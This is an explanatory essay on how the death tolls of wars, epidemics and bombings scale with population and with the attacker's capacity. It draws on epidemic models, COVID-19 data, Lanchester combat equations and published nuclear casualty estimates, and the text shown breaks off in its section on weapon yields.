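# Does a Catastrophe's Death Toll Grow with the Population It Strikes? Epidemics, Weapons and AI

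## What it means for a death toll to grow with population

The number of people who die in a war, an epidemic or another catastrophe depends partly on the size of the population when it began. The strength of this relationship varies between kinds of catastrophe, which matters to anyone who uses the past to judge how bad a future disaster could be. The world's population has grown from about 240 million in the eighth century to more than eight billion today. A forecaster using an eighth-century death toll could leave it unchanged, scale it up in proportion to population growth, or adjust it in some other way. People who use wars and epidemics as a guide to the harm that artificial intelligence (AI) might do face the same choice, but theirs is harder because the means of harm may grow with computing power instead of population.

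Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, collected 565 wars and other episodes of mass violence from the past two thousand years, each with more than 3,000 dead, and restated the tolls for the 7.2 billion people alive in 2015. Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, did the same for 72 epidemics, going back to the plague that struck Athens in 429 BC. The formula is identical in both papers:

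rescaled toll = recorded toll × (world population today ÷ world population then)

Cirillo and Taleb apply the same per-capita rescaling to wars and epidemics, which is puzzling because germs and bombs work differently. A germ can infect twice as many people in a population twice as large, since each patient passes it on, but a larger population doesn't give a bomber more bombs. However, Cirillo and Taleb rescaled wars mainly for comparison with the psychologist Steven Pinker, whose 2011 book *The Better Angels of Our Nature* measured violence relative to world population, and they warn that the method "tends to inflate past conflicts". For epidemics, they base their main estimates on recorded deaths and give the rescaled figures alongside.

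### Two exponents

The *population acted on*, N, is everyone a harmful process could affect. The process's *reach* is the number of people it does affect, such as those who catch a disease or are where bombs fall. The *toll*, D, is the number who die, so it equals the reach times the share of affected people who die. *Capacity*, K, is how much harm the source can deliver in a given time. One might count it in bombs, soldiers or, for some AI harms, running copies of a program.

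Suppose someone knows the toll of a past event, D₀, and wants the toll D₁ of a similar event with a different population and a different capacity. The general form is

D₁/D₀ = (N₁/N₀)^b × (K₁/K₀)^c, with D never above N.

Here b is the population exponent and c is the capacity exponent. The easiest way to understand each is to change either population or capacity and hold the other fixed.

Suppose an army attacks a province of one million people and kills 10,000 of them before it runs out of arrows. Now suppose the province has two million people and the army has the same number of arrows. If the army still kills 10,000, population made no difference to the toll, and b = 0. If it kills 20,000, the same 1 percent of the province dies, and b = 1. That would be surprising for an army short of arrows, but it is possible because archers miss less often when they shoot into a denser crowd. If b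 = 0.5, the toll rises by a factor of the square root of two, to about 14,100.

Suppose the number of weapons doubles while the population stays fixed. An army that killed 10,000 people out of a million still had plenty of targets, so twice as many arrows should kill about 20,000, and c = 1. For an infection, capacity might mean the number of sick travellers who bring the disease in. Twenty travellers instead of ten will usually start much the same epidemic a little sooner, so c is close to 0.

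The limit on D matters because the exponents do not stay constant. Once the army has more than enough arrows to kill everyone in the province, further arrows kill nobody, so c drops to 0. The toll then equals the population, so a province with twice the people loses twice as many, provided the army still has arrows to spare, and b rises to 1. An exponent therefore holds only over some range, and a value that fits small events may fail for very large ones. Recorded events have fallen well short of killing the whole world population. The deadliest war by share in Cirillo and Taleb's data, the Three Kingdoms conflict in third-century China, killed about 19 percent of humanity. Cirillo and Taleb put the Black Death's toll at 137.5 million out of 392 million people, or 35 percent.

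In these terms, anyone who treats a rescaled toll as a forecast has assumed that b = 1 and that capacity makes no difference.

### The An Lushan rebellion and the Antonine plague

In 755 An Lushan, a frontier general of China's Tang dynasty, rebelled against the emperor, starting a civil war that lasted until 763. Cirillo and Taleb estimate that it killed 13 million people when the world's population was 240 million. By 2015 the population was 29.9 times as large. If capacity is held fixed, the last factor in the formula equals 1 and the death toll depends only on b. The same rebellion in the world of 2015 would kill 13 million people if b = 0, about 71 million (13 million × √29.9) if b = 0.5, and about 389 million if b = 1, the same figure as per-capita rescaling gives.

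The Antonine plague, an epidemic that spread through the Roman empire between 165 and 180, killed between 5 and 10 million people. Cirillo and Taleb take the average, 7.5 million, which was 3.7 percent of a world population of 202 million, and arrive at about 283 million deaths for today's population. For an epidemic, b = 1 at least has a mechanism, because each infected person can infect others. Applying b = 1 to the rebellion requires a mechanism too, one that explains why Tang armies of the same size, with the same swords and grain, would have killed thirty times as many people if the world's population had been thirty times as large.

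The choice of b can also change which of two events looks worse. In *Additional comments on Cirillo and Taleb(2014)*, Taleb rescales the Second World War's toll from 73 million recorded deaths to 227 million. The table shows all three events in millions of deaths, with capacity fixed. As in the original papers, "today" means a world of 7.2 billion people for the wars and 7.64 billion for the plague.

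| Event | World population then | Toll today if b = 0 | If b = 0.5 | If b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonine plague | 202 | 7.5 | 46 | 283 |
| An Lushan rebellion | 240 | 13 | 71 | 389 |
| Second World War | 2,307 | 73 | 129 | 227 |

The Second World War is nearly six times as deadly as the rebellion if b = 0, but the rebellion is far deadlier if b = 1. The order switches when b is about 0.76. A list of wars by share of the world killed is fine as a list of shares, but someone who reads it as a list of what those wars would do now assumes that b = 1, probably without noticing.

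Historians dispute the figure of 13 million. Cirillo and Taleb record a low estimate of 8 million and a high one of 36 million. The high estimate is the difference between two Tang censuses, which counted 52.9 million people in 755 and 16.9 million in 764. But a government that has lost provinces and tax collectors counts fewer people whether or not they have died, and Cirillo and Taleb allow that even 13 million could be ten times too high. Rescaling with b = 1 multiplies the toll, and any error in it, by about 30. A true toll of 1.3 million becomes 39 million today, and one of 36 million becomes nearly 1.1 billion. The higher figure is about 28 times the lower, so for this rebellion the uncertainty about the death toll is roughly as large as the uncertainty about the exponent.

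### Whose population?

So far "population" has meant the world total, because Cirillo and Taleb use it, but that is often the wrong number. Suppose country A bombs country B while country C stays out. If B's population doubles, N doubles, and the effect on the toll depends on b. If A's population doubles, A may be able to build more aircraft and train more crews. That would raise K, and the effect on the toll would depend on c. If C's population doubles, the toll stays the same but becomes a smaller share of the world population.

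In a civil war, A and B are the same country. The Tang armies drew their soldiers and food from the population that the war was killing, so a larger China would have had more potential victims and, very likely, more soldiers. If armies stay a constant share of the population, doubling the population multiplies the toll by 2 to the power b + c. A war with b = 0 and c = 1 would kill twice as many people in a country twice the size, exactly as if b were 1 and the armies had not grown. Death tolls and populations from past civil wars are therefore not enough to estimate b.

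Rescaling by world population gives its strangest results for local events. The plague of Athens killed about 88,000 people when the world held perhaps 50 million, and Cirillo and Taleb rescale that toll to 13.4 million. Greece today has only about 10 million inhabitants, so if the population acted on is that of Greece, the rescaled toll breaks the rule that D cannot exceed N. The figure makes sense as a share of humanity, or if we assume a modern plague of Athens would spread beyond Greece.

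That assumption has some basis. Cirillo and Taleb observe that a conflict in ancient Italy could affect Gaul but not Australia, whereas a conflict in the Middle East could now, in principle, start a world war. The population exposed to a conflict can therefore grow much faster than the world's population, because people who were once out of range no longer are. In such cases, world population growth would understate N₁/N₀.

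Scholars who ask whether war is in decline face a similar problem. *Is War Less Deadly?*, a teaching chapter on conflict data, describes three denominators for battle deaths: world population, which Pinker uses; the populations of the countries at war, which the political scientist Bear Braumoeller prefers; and the military personnel of those countries. In data for 1816 to 2014, all three rates fall over time, while the absolute size of wars shows no trend even though the world's population grew. This is weak evidence that b = 0, because b describes how the toll changes with population when capacity is fixed, and weapons, armies and battlefield medicine all changed over those two centuries.

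The falling rates are no easier to interpret. Mershon Center's *An End to War?* reports Braumoeller's objection that a decline in war deaths per head may mean only that population grew faster than deaths. If N is the world population and capacity is fixed, the share of people who die changes in proportion to N^(b−1), so for any b below 1 the share falls as the population grows, even if nobody has become more peaceful. By the 13 million estimate, the An Lushan rebellion killed 5.4 percent of humanity. With b = 0.5, a repeat today would kill more than five times as many people but only 1 percent of humanity.

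### The causal question and the moral one

It is easy to confuse the causal question of whether more people would have meant more deaths with the moral question of whether the number or the share of dead matters more. Cirillo and Taleb come close to doing this when they explain their doubts about rescaling. Right after saying that it inflates past conflicts, they quote the psychologist Robert Epstein, who asked of Pinker's figures, "why should we be content with only a relative decrease?" In *Book Review*, his 2011 review of Pinker's book for *Scientific American*, Epstein went on to suggest that by this logic Pinker would be satisfied with two million war deaths in 2050 if the world had reached nine billion people. Epstein is making a moral complaint, that two million deaths are no smaller a loss because more people are alive elsewhere.

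There is still a good reason to divide war deaths by world population. Spagat and van Weezel (2018), in *On the Decline of War*, want to know the probability that a random person will die in a war, and the share of people killed is the right unit for that. Braumoeller agrees in Mershon Center's *Is War Really Disappearing?*, though he denies that the same figure shows how ready states are to fight. Spagat and van Weezel also accept that a war with a million dead is a disaster whether the world has five billion people or nine billion.

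These views about value don't determine b. Someone who agrees with Epstein that numbers are what matter can still expect a plague to kill in proportion to population, and someone who cares only about the share of people killed can still expect a bombing raid to kill the same number in a larger country. A forecaster needs the causal answer, whatever the right view about value, and the rest of this discussion pursues the causal question.

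The value of b affects how often we should expect very large wars. Cirillo and Taleb calculated that wars with at least 10 million dead started an average of 133 years apart when they used the recorded tolls, and 52 years apart when they used tolls rescaled to the 2015 population. With capacity fixed, the longer gap is the one to use for a war that kills 10 million people today if b = 0, and the shorter gap if b = 1. Both averages come from a data set that other researchers had not been allowed to examine, as Spagat and van Weezel complained.

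Both also leave out changes in capacity. Michael Spagat had raised this problem in Sense About Science USA's *Is the Risk of War Declining?* (2015). He accepted dividing by world population but objected to treating two thousand years of war, from Roman shield formations to nuclear attacks, as the output of one unchanging process. A forecaster who carries an ancient toll forward on that basis sets K₁/K₀ to 1 in the formula, which implies that a state with nuclear weapons can do no more harm than a Roman legion.

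## Epidemics: harm that passes from one victim to the next

Unlike a legion, which had to bring every weapon it used, an infection spreads through the people it infects. This is *self-propagating harm*, in which each victim helps to produce the next. As the number of victims grows, new ones can follow faster, until few people are left to infect. Computer worms spread between machines in the same way.

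A harm that reproduces as it spreads could well kill in proportion to population (b = 1). Whether it does so depends on how many people each patient meets and whether that number changes as the population grows.

### The standard epidemic model

Epidemiologists usually start from the SIR model, which goes back to a 1927 paper by Kermack and McKendrick. It sorts a population of N people into three groups: S susceptible people, who can catch the disease; I infectious people, who have it and can pass it on; and R removed people, who have recovered with immunity or died. In the model, everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else.

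*Compartmental Epidemiological Models* (Barz, Furlanetto and Sasse, 2026) builds the model from one susceptible person's risk of infection. Her daily risk is the number of people she meets in a day, times the share of the population that is infectious, times the chance that meeting an infectious person infects her. If she meets ten people a day, 2 percent of the population is infectious and the chance of transmission is 5 percent, her risk is 10 × 0.02 × 0.05, or 1 percent a day.

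Let β be the number of daily meetings times the chance of transmission, which is 0.5 in this example. Let γ be the share of infectious people who recover or die each day, so that a patient stays infectious for 1/γ days on average. The three groups then change as follows:

dS/dt = −β × S × I/N

dI/dt = β × S × I/N − γ × I

dR/dt = γ × I

The first patient in a population with no immunity infects about β people a day for 1/γ days, or about β/γ people in total. This total is the basic reproduction number, R0. If β is 0.5 and the patient is infectious for three days, R0 is 1.5.

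As the epidemic goes on, patients meet more and more people who are already immune. Each patient infects only R0 × S/N others, and once that number drops below 1, the epidemic starts to shrink. With R0 = 1.5, this happens when a third of the population has caught the disease. The population has then reached herd immunity, but Bootsma, Chan and colleagues (2024) warn in *The effect of host population heterogeneity on epidemic outbreaks* that many more cases may follow, because people who are still infectious keep infecting others.

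To find z, the share of the population that has caught the disease by the end, divide the first equation by the third. Time drops out and leaves dS/dR = −R0 × S/N. If almost everyone was susceptible at the start, the solution is S = N × exp(−R0 × R/N). When the epidemic is over nobody is infectious, so R = zN and S = (1 − z)N. Putting these in gives the final-size equation:

z = 1 − exp(−R0 × z)

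Because z appears on both sides, one has to solve the equation numerically. For R0 = 1.5, z is 58 percent, well above the third at which the epidemic began to shrink. For measles, Barz and colleagues use an R0 of 12.5, at which fewer than one person in 100,000 would escape infection.

The population size N cancels out, so the disease infects the same share of a town as of a country, as long as R0 is the same in both.

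People differ in how easily they catch a disease and how readily they pass it on. El Khalifi (2026), in *Dependence Structure and Epidemic Outcomes in Heterogeneous SIR Models*, shows that differences in susceptibility alone lower the infected share, but that the share can rise if the people who catch the disease most easily also spread it most. El Khalifi's equations don't contain N, so these differences change z but not b, provided that large and small populations have the same mix of people.

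### Do people in larger populations meet more people?

In the model, b depends on how R0 changes as the population grows. The simplest assumption is that each person meets the same number of others however large the population is, which epidemiologists call *frequency-dependent transmission*. R0 and z then stay constant, so doubling the population doubles the number of infections. If the same share of those infected die, the death toll also doubles, and b = 1.

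Under *density-dependent transmission*, the number of people each person meets is proportional to population density. Suppose a disease has an R0 of 1.5 in a city of one million, where it infects about 583,000 people. If the city grows to two million within the same boundaries, everyone meets twice as many people and R0 rises to 3. The disease then infects about 1.88 million people, or 94 percent of the population instead of 58 percent. Doubling the population has multiplied infections by 3.2, so b is about 1.7. If the city had doubled its area as well, its density and R0 would not have changed, and b would be 1 again.

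Cardoso and Gonçalves (2020), in *Urban Scaling of COVID-19 Epidemics*, tested both assumptions on early data from counties in the United States and cities in Brazil and Germany. Neither fitted well. Contacts per person rose roughly with the cube root of population, so doubling the population increased them by about 26 percent. The table applies both assumptions and the cube-root relationship to a population that doubles within a fixed area.

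| R0 before | Contacts per person | R0 after | Share infected, before and after | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | unchanged | 1.5 | 58%, 58% | 1 |
| 1.5 | up 26% | 1.9 | 58%, 76% | 1.4 |
| 1.5 | doubled | 3 | 58%, 94% | 1.7 |
| 3 | unchanged | 3 | 94%, 94% | 1 |
| 3 | up 26% | 3.8 | 94%, 97% | 1.05 |
| 3 | doubled | 6 | 94%, 99.7% | 1.08 |

Extra contacts matter most for a disease that spreads only moderately well, because it leaves many people uninfected who could still catch it. A disease with an R0 of 3 already reaches nearly everyone, so b is close to 1 under either assumption. Cardoso and Gonçalves also found that population had less effect on contacts when they compared metropolitan areas than when they compared counties, and less still when they compared whole states. A forecaster therefore has less reason to set b above 1 when scaling an epidemic from one country to another than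 when comparing neighbouring towns.

### What happens when R0 crosses 1

All the examples so far have an R0 above 1. If R0 is below 1, each case produces less than one new case on average, and the outbreak dies out by itself. An outbreak that starts from one case then infects an average of 1/(1 − R0) people (Ben-Naim and Krapivsky, 2012, *Scaling Behavior of Threshold Epidemics*). With R0 = 0.9 that is ten people, whether in a city of one million or a country of 100 million. So b = 0, even though the disease passes from person to person.

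The capacity exponent c also changes at R0 = 1. Below that threshold, ten infected travellers cause ten small outbreaks and twenty cause twenty, so c = 1. Above it, c is close to 0 because, as Bootsma and colleagues point out, even very few introduced cases can lead to a large epidemic whose size depends on R0.

At R0 = 1, the average outbreak size grows as N^(1/3), the cube root of the population, so a population eight times as large has an average outbreak only twice as large. Ben-Naim and Krapivsky, who credit the mathematician Anders Martin-Löf with this result, explain it by estimating the average in two ways. Let M be the size of the largest likely outbreak. By the time M people have caught the disease, the shortage of susceptible people has lowered the reproduction number to 1 − M/N, and the formula for small outbreaks then gives an average of N/M. At the threshold, the probability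 of an outbreak of size n also falls as n^(−3/2), which makes the average grow as M^(1/2). The two estimates agree only if M grows as N^(2/3) and the average as N^(1/3). In simulations of up to a billion people, the average outbreak size closely followed the cube root.

This in-between case is rare in large populations. It covers values of R0 within roughly 0.01 of 1 for a population of a million, and within roughly 0.1 of 1 for a population of a thousand.

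Population growth can also carry a disease across the threshold. Suppose transmission is density-dependent and R0 is 0.9 in a city of one million, where a single case leads to ten infections on average. If the population doubles in the same area, R0 becomes 1.8. A single case still has a 56 percent chance of causing only a small outbreak, but otherwise the disease infects 73 percent of the city, or nearly 1.5 million people. The average outbreak grows from ten people to about 650,000. For a doubling to produce that increase, b would have to be about 16, which means that no single exponent works across the threshold. A long record of small outbreaks is therefore poor evidence of what the same disease would do in a more crowded population.

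### Measles in cities and distemper in seals

Textbooks often classify diseases as frequency-dependent or density-dependent according to how they spread. Sexually transmitted diseases count as frequency-dependent because people don't take more sexual partners when their city grows. Airborne diseases count as density-dependent, and Barz and colleagues put measles and influenza in this group.

The measurements don't follow this rule. *Pathogens, Social Networks, and the Paradox of Transmission Scaling* (Ferrari, Perkins and colleagues, 2011) reviewed studies that compared host populations of different sizes. In England and Wales, the R0 of measles was about the same in small towns as in large cities. Whooping cough, diphtheria and scarlet fever showed the same pattern, and so did phocine distemper, a relative of measles that kills seals. But a sexually transmitted mite of ladybirds spread faster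 at high density, because crowded ladybirds mated with more partners.

The age at which people catch a disease provides another test. For a disease that is always present and gives lasting immunity, the average age at infection is roughly life expectancy divided by R0. If R0 rose with population, people in larger populations would catch the disease younger. Surveys of hepatitis B show no such trend across populations ranging from a village of a few hundred people to more than ten million. Rubella data from the Mexican states show no such trend either.

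But within a single population, measles and seal distemper behave as if transmission were density-dependent, because it slows as the disease removes susceptible hosts. Ferrari and colleagues count the success of vaccination and culling campaigns against smallpox, rabies and foot-and-mouth disease as similar evidence. Measles and seal distemper therefore seemed to fit one model across populations and the other within them.

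Ferrari and colleagues suspected that the problem was the assumption, made in both models, that everyone can meet everyone. They simulated epidemics on networks of 100 to 10,000 individuals, each of whom could infect only their own contacts. In the networks of 100, individuals had six contacts on average. As the networks grew, this average stayed at six in some, rose with the square root of the population in others, and rose in proportion to the population in the rest, reaching 600 at 10,000 individuals. In every network, an individual's risk depended on the number of their contacts who were infectious, so transmission was density-dependent at the local scale.

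When the average number of contacts per individual stayed at six, transmission looked frequency-dependent in comparisons between networks. It looked density-dependent only when contacts rose in full proportion to population. This held whether contacts were spread fairly evenly or a few individuals had very many.

School classes show why. A child's risk of measles depends on how many classmates have it, and it falls as classmates become immune. But a city with ten times as many children has ten times as many classes of the same size. For human diseases this is the best argument for b = 1, because time and space limit how many people anyone can meet. The argument would fail for a population whose members gained contacts in proportion to its size, but Ferrari and colleagues say such cases are rare in the literature.

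### Can a disease wipe out its hosts?

The toll D can never exceed the population N, and whether a lethal disease could reach that limit depends on the type of transmission. Under density-dependent transmission, each survivor meets fewer others as the population shrinks. R0 falls below 1 while some hosts are still alive, so the disease dies out before they do. Under frequency-dependent transmission, each survivor has as many contacts as before, however few hosts remain. Ferrari and colleagues note that a lethal disease with an R0 above 2 should then drive both its hosts and itself to extinction.

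The final-size equation always leaves somebody uninfected, but it assumes that removed people still take up a share of everyone's contacts. Recovered people do, which shields the rest, but dead people don't, so the effect of deaths on transmission depends on whether survivors replace the contacts they have lost. In the network simulations they didn't, and transmission fell as the epidemic went on. Animals that seek each other out to mate or to live in groups may well replace lost contacts.

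Extinctions of this kind seem to be uncommon. Ferrari and colleagues cite a review by de Castro and Bolker in which only one of 43 papers had direct evidence that a disease had wiped out its host. The review counted papers instead of diseases, and it is hard to establish what killed a population that no longer exists, so one in 43 is not the probability that a disease wipes out its host. Some cases are still worrying. A contagious facial cancer remained common among Tasmanian devils even as their numbers collapsed. Researchers have linked a skin fungus to extinctions of amphibians, and in tadpoles the fungus's transmission followed the share of infected animals more closely than their density.

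So the models that best fit human diseases across populations also imply less protection against extinction. But most human diseases kill only a small share of the people they infect, and for those diseases the difference between the models hardly affects the death toll.

### COVID-19 in large and small places

Researchers could estimate exponents directly for COVID-19 by comparing thousands of places during the same pandemic. Cruz, Enquist and Burger (2025), in *Scaling COVID-19 rates with population size in the United States*, fitted a power of population to the cases and deaths in US counties for each day of four waves. Within each wave, the exponent for cases rose to a peak and then slowly declined. The table gives the peaks.

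| Wave | Exponent for cases | Exponent for deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original virus | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| Alpha | 1.19 | 0.83 |
| Delta | 1.06 | 0.79 |
| Omicron | 1.18 | 0.93 |

With an exponent of 1.25 for cases and 0.79 for deaths, a county with ten times the population has about 18 times the cases and about six times the deaths. Larger counties had more cases per head but generally fewer deaths per head.

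Cruz and colleagues give several likely reasons for the gap between cases and deaths. Small counties have proportionally more residents over 60, who are much more likely to die of COVID-19. They also have fewer medical specialists, and fewer residents accepted vaccination. These differences raise the share of infected people who die in small counties, although lower vaccination also helps the virus spread there. Cases and deaths in the same epidemic can therefore have different exponents. The method may also make the exponent for deaths too low, because it leaves out counties with no deaths, most of which are presumably small.

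In Brazil the exponents moved in the other direction. *City size and the spreading of COVID-19 in Brazil* (Ribeiro, Sunahara and colleagues, 2020) counted days from the day each city first recorded two cases, or two deaths, in one day. After 75 days the exponent was 0.77 for cases and 0.85 for deaths. By the last measurable date, after four to five months, it had risen to 1.04 for cases and 1.12 for deaths. These exponents imply that São Paulo, with 12 million people, would have 39 percent fewer deaths per head than Maringá, a city of 420,000, on the earlier date and 50 percent more on the later one.

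Ribeiro and colleagues attribute the early advantage of large cities partly to their younger residents and to their hospitals, since intensive-care beds in Brazil rise faster than population, with an exponent of 1.16. Their method of counting days from the start of each city's outbreak probably contributes too. Every city starts with about the same small number of cases, whatever its size, so the exponent has to begin low and can rise only as the outbreaks grow. Cruz and colleagues used calendar dates. The virus often reached large counties first, which raises the exponent early in a wave and lets it fall as smaller counties catch up. An exponent from the middle of an epidemic therefore partly reflects timing, so forecasters need the exponent from the end.

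Evidence from Europe also suggests that crowding raised the number of deaths. After adjusting for age, deprivation and other local differences, *The importance of saturating density dependence for population-level predictions of SARS-CoV-2 resurgence* found that COVID-19 deaths in England rose with population density up to a certain level and then levelled off. *Territorial differences in the spread of COVID-19 in European regions* reports higher excess mortality in urban regions during the first wave. Excess mortality compares deaths from all causes with the number expected in a normal year, so differences in testing between urban and rural areas don't distort it.

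The American peaks and the two Brazilian estimates for deaths give values of b from 0.79 to 1.12, so a place with ten times the population has between 6 and 13 times the deaths. The range is wide, but all of it is far from b = 0.

### Isolation and connection

Connections between populations can increase N, the population acted on, even if b stays at 1. Suppose ten islands have 1,000 people each. If nobody travels between them, an infection that lands on one island can reach at most 1,000 people. With regular ferries, it can reach all 10,000.

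In 1918 a ship from New Zealand brought pandemic influenza to Western Samoa, where it killed about a fifth of the population within a few months. In neighbouring American Samoa the governor imposed a strict quarantine, and nobody died of the disease. No exponent applied to the sizes of the two populations would have predicted this difference. Isolation protects people only while it lasts, because a population that has never been exposed to a disease has no immunity to it.

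More ordinary differences in how connected cities are have a less obvious effect. In *Impact of inter-city interactions on disease scaling*, Loureiro, Neto and colleagues (2025) modelled cases of seven infectious diseases in Brazilian cities in 2010, using each city's population and the number of people who commuted into or out of it. Population and commuters together predicted cases much better than population alone. In 66 to 95 percent of cities, depending on the disease, a 1 percent rise in both was associated with a rise of less than 1 percent in cases. Population had more influence than commuting, and in most cities more commuters were associated with fewer cases of syphilis and whooping cough.

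Commuting itself is unlikely to prevent syphilis. Loureiro and colleagues suggest that small, isolated towns gain better health and living conditions as they grow and form links with other places. These diseases were also already circulating throughout Brazil, so a few more commuters hardly affected whether a town would be exposed. For a new disease that has reached only one place, the main question is whether other places will be exposed at all, and the example of Samoa is a better guide to that than the commuting data.

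### Behaviour, medicine and the historical record

An obvious objection to b = 1 is that people respond to an epidemic. They stay at home and close schools, and doctors learn how to treat patients. *Remarks on a Scaling Theory of Spread of COVID-19* (Kartalov and Vitanov, 2026) reports that Bulgaria's omicron wave of early 2022 infected more people than any other wave, yet weekly deaths peaked lower than in late 2020, before vaccines were available.

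Responses like these reduce death tolls, but they change b only if they differ between large and small populations. Suppose one country has ten times as many people as another, and both impose a lockdown that stops the epidemic. If each government acts after the thousandth death, both countries end up with a little over 1,000 deaths, and b is close to 0. If each acts when one person in 10,000 has died, the larger country has ten times as many deaths, and b = 1. Epidemics tend toward b = 1, but better hospitals in large cities would lower b, and slower decisions in large countries would raise it.

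The longest record, in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (Marani, Katul and colleagues, 2021), covers 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945. The paper leaves out epidemics that vaccines or effective treatments ended, so that it covers only diseases that ran their course without modern medicine. For each epidemic with a known toll, it divides deaths by the world population and by the epidemic's duration in years. The influenza of 1918 to 1920 killed 5.7 people per thousand per year on this measure.

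A single probability curve fitted epidemics from the whole period, although the world's population roughly quadrupled during it. This is consistent with b = 1 but is not strong evidence for it. If b were 0, the typical share of people killed should have fallen to about a quarter of its earlier value, but the shares in the data range over a factor of nearly 10,000, so a fourfold decline could easily go unnoticed. Changes in travel and sanitation over those centuries could also have hidden a different value of b.

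The number of epidemics per year was much less stable, varying ninefold. Marani and colleagues estimate that an epidemic at least as intense as the 1918 influenza was likely to occur once in 91 years at the time, but would now occur about once in 400 years. With b = 1, such an epidemic would kill about 46 million people a year in a world of eight billion. Rescaling the toll this way gives the size of a repeat, but forecasters still have to estimate its likelihood separately.

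Marani and colleagues also show how much the response to an epidemic can affect its death toll. By mid-2021 COVID-19 had killed people at a rate of 0.33 per thousand per year. They cite modelling which suggests that some countries would have had up to eight times as many deaths without restrictions on contact. Applying that factor to the whole world gives 2.6 per thousand per year, nearly half the intensity of the 1918 influenza. A forecaster who multiplies the recorded COVID-19 toll by population growth therefore assumes that people will respond as strongly next time.

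## Bombs and guns: harm limited by what the attacker can deliver

An epidemic produces new carriers as it spreads, but an air raid ends when the bombers have dropped their bombs. The raid is an example of *capacity-limited harm*, which stops growing when the source runs out of means, even if potential victims remain. For a rifleman who picks his targets, the toll depends on his supplies and not on the size of the population, so b = 0 and c = 1. For a bomb that kills everyone nearby, whether this holds depends on where the extra people live. It does not hold for an attacker with more than enough weapons.

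### Aimed and unaimed fire

During the First World War the English engineer Frederick Lanchester devised equations for how fast two armies destroy each other. MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, explains the two main versions. Suppose K soldiers shoot at an enemy force of N, and each hits h enemies an hour. If they can see and choose their targets, the enemy's numbers change at the rate

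dN/dt = −h × K

N does not appear on the right-hand side. A hundred riflemen who each hit one enemy an hour cause 100 casualties an hour, whether they face 1,000 enemies or 2,000. So b = 0 and c = 1.

Now suppose the enemy hides in a wood of area A, and K guns shell the wood at random. The gunners' success depends on how many people happen to be where the shells land. If each gun's shells cover an area h in an hour, then

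dN/dt = −h × K × N/A

N/A is the density of people in the wood. Twice as many soldiers in the same wood suffer twice the losses, so b = 1. If the force doubles but spreads over twice the area, the density and the losses stay the same, so b = 0. MacKay points out that this is a good reason to disperse and hide tanks, because an enemy who can't aim has to fire at the whole area.

Aimed fire gives large armies a big advantage. An army that doubles in size shoots twice as much but loses soldiers no faster, because its losses depend only on the number of enemies shooting at it. In Lanchester's model, an army's fighting strength therefore rises with the square of its numbers, so an army twice as large as its opponent wins even if each enemy soldier is three times as effective.

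Real battles fit these equations only roughly. Researchers have tried them on Iwo Jima, Kursk and the Ardennes, and, according to *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025), on the present war in Ukraine. In an analysis of a range of battles that MacKay reports, an army's losses rose with its own numbers to the power 0.75 (b) and with the enemy's numbers to the power 0.45 (c). Taken at face value, these exponents are far from the obvious guess. But the best-fitting exponents vary enormously from battle to battle, and large armies tend to fight other large armies, which makes the effects of the two sides' numbers hard to separate. Even riflemen have to find their targets, and that takes less time when there are more targets.

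### Random bombs on a city

The civilians in a city don't shoot back, so the attacker's capacity does not shrink during the attack. Suppose K weapons land at random on a city of area A, and each kills everyone within an area a. The chance that one weapon kills a given resident is a/A, and the chance that she survives it is 1 − a/A. To survive the whole attack she has to survive every weapon, which has a probability of (1 − a/A)^K. When a is small compared with A, this is very close to exp(−aK/A), so

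share killed = 1 − exp(−aK/A)

The unaimed-fire equation gives the same result if K stays constant.

If a city of one million people covers 100 square kilometres and is attacked with 20 weapons that each kill everyone in an area of one square kilometre, aK/A is 0.2 and the attack kills 18.1 percent of residents, or about 181,000 people. If the city grows to two million within the same boundaries, the share killed stays the same and the toll doubles to about 363,000. If it grows to two million by spreading over 200 square kilometres, the share falls to 9.5 percent and the toll is about 190,000.

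So b is 1 if the city becomes denser and about 0.07 if it spreads out. The toll never passes 200,000 however far the city spreads, because 20 weapons cover at most 20 square kilometres, each with 10,000 people. The table shows the same calculation for larger attacks.

| Weapons | 1 million people, 100 km² | 2 million, 100 km² | 2 million, 200 km² | b if the city spreads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 181,000 | 363,000 | 190,000 | 0.07 |
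| 200 | 865,000 | 1,729,000 | 1,264,000 | 0.55 |
| 400 | 982,000 | 1,963,000 | 1,729,000 | 0.82 |

With 400 weapons the city is close to saturation, like the province whose attackers had more arrows than they needed. At a constant density, doubling both the city's size and the number of weapons doubles the toll and leaves the share killed unchanged. The exponents b and c therefore always add up to 1 at that density, so saturation raises b by as much as it lowers c.

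### The same bomb in different countries

Nuclear weapons provide a more realistic test because their lethal area is so large. Toon, Turco and colleagues (2007), in *Atmospheric effects and societal consequences of regional scale nuclear conflicts*, used records from Hiroshima to estimate the probability of death at a distance of r kilometres from a 15-kiloton explosion:

probability of death = exp(−r²/(2 × 1.15²))

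The death rate is about 69 percent at one kilometre and 22 percent at two. Total deaths across all distances are the same as if the weapon killed everyone within an area of 8.3 square kilometres and nobody outside it. A bomb over the middle of a city with 10,000 people per square kilometre would therefore kill about 83,000, whether the city had one million inhabitants or ten million.

Toon and colleagues applied the formula to the most densely populated place in each of 13 countries. The same bomb would kill 126,000 people in the United Kingdom, 206,000 in the United States, 612,000 in Egypt and 760,000 in China. Egypt's toll is about three times that of the United States, although the United States has several times as many people.

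They also calculated the deaths from 50 such bombs on each country's densest areas. The bombs would kill 7.4 million people in Iran and 2.9 million in the United Kingdom, although Iran had 64 million people and the United Kingdom 56 million by the 1999 counts in *The U.S. Nuclear War Plan* by McKinzie, Cochran and colleagues (2001). The United States, with 4.6 times the British population, would lose 1.4 times as many people as the United Kingdom, which corresponds to a b of about 0.2. China, with nearly 23 times the British population, would lose 5.8 times as many, which corresponds to a b of about 0.56. These comparisons can't isolate the effect of population, because the countries also differ in how they build their cities, but they do show that a country's population is a poor guide to how many people live in the areas bombed.

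### When extra weapons stop adding much

*Nuclear war between Israel and Iran* estimates what a single weapon of various sizes would do to Karaj, an Iranian city of 1.1 million.

| Yield (kilotons) | Deaths | Share of population |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 157,960 | 14% |
| 50 | 325,860 | 29% |
| 100 | 508,030 | 45% |
| 250 | 744,100 | 66% |
| 500 | 891,190 | 79% |

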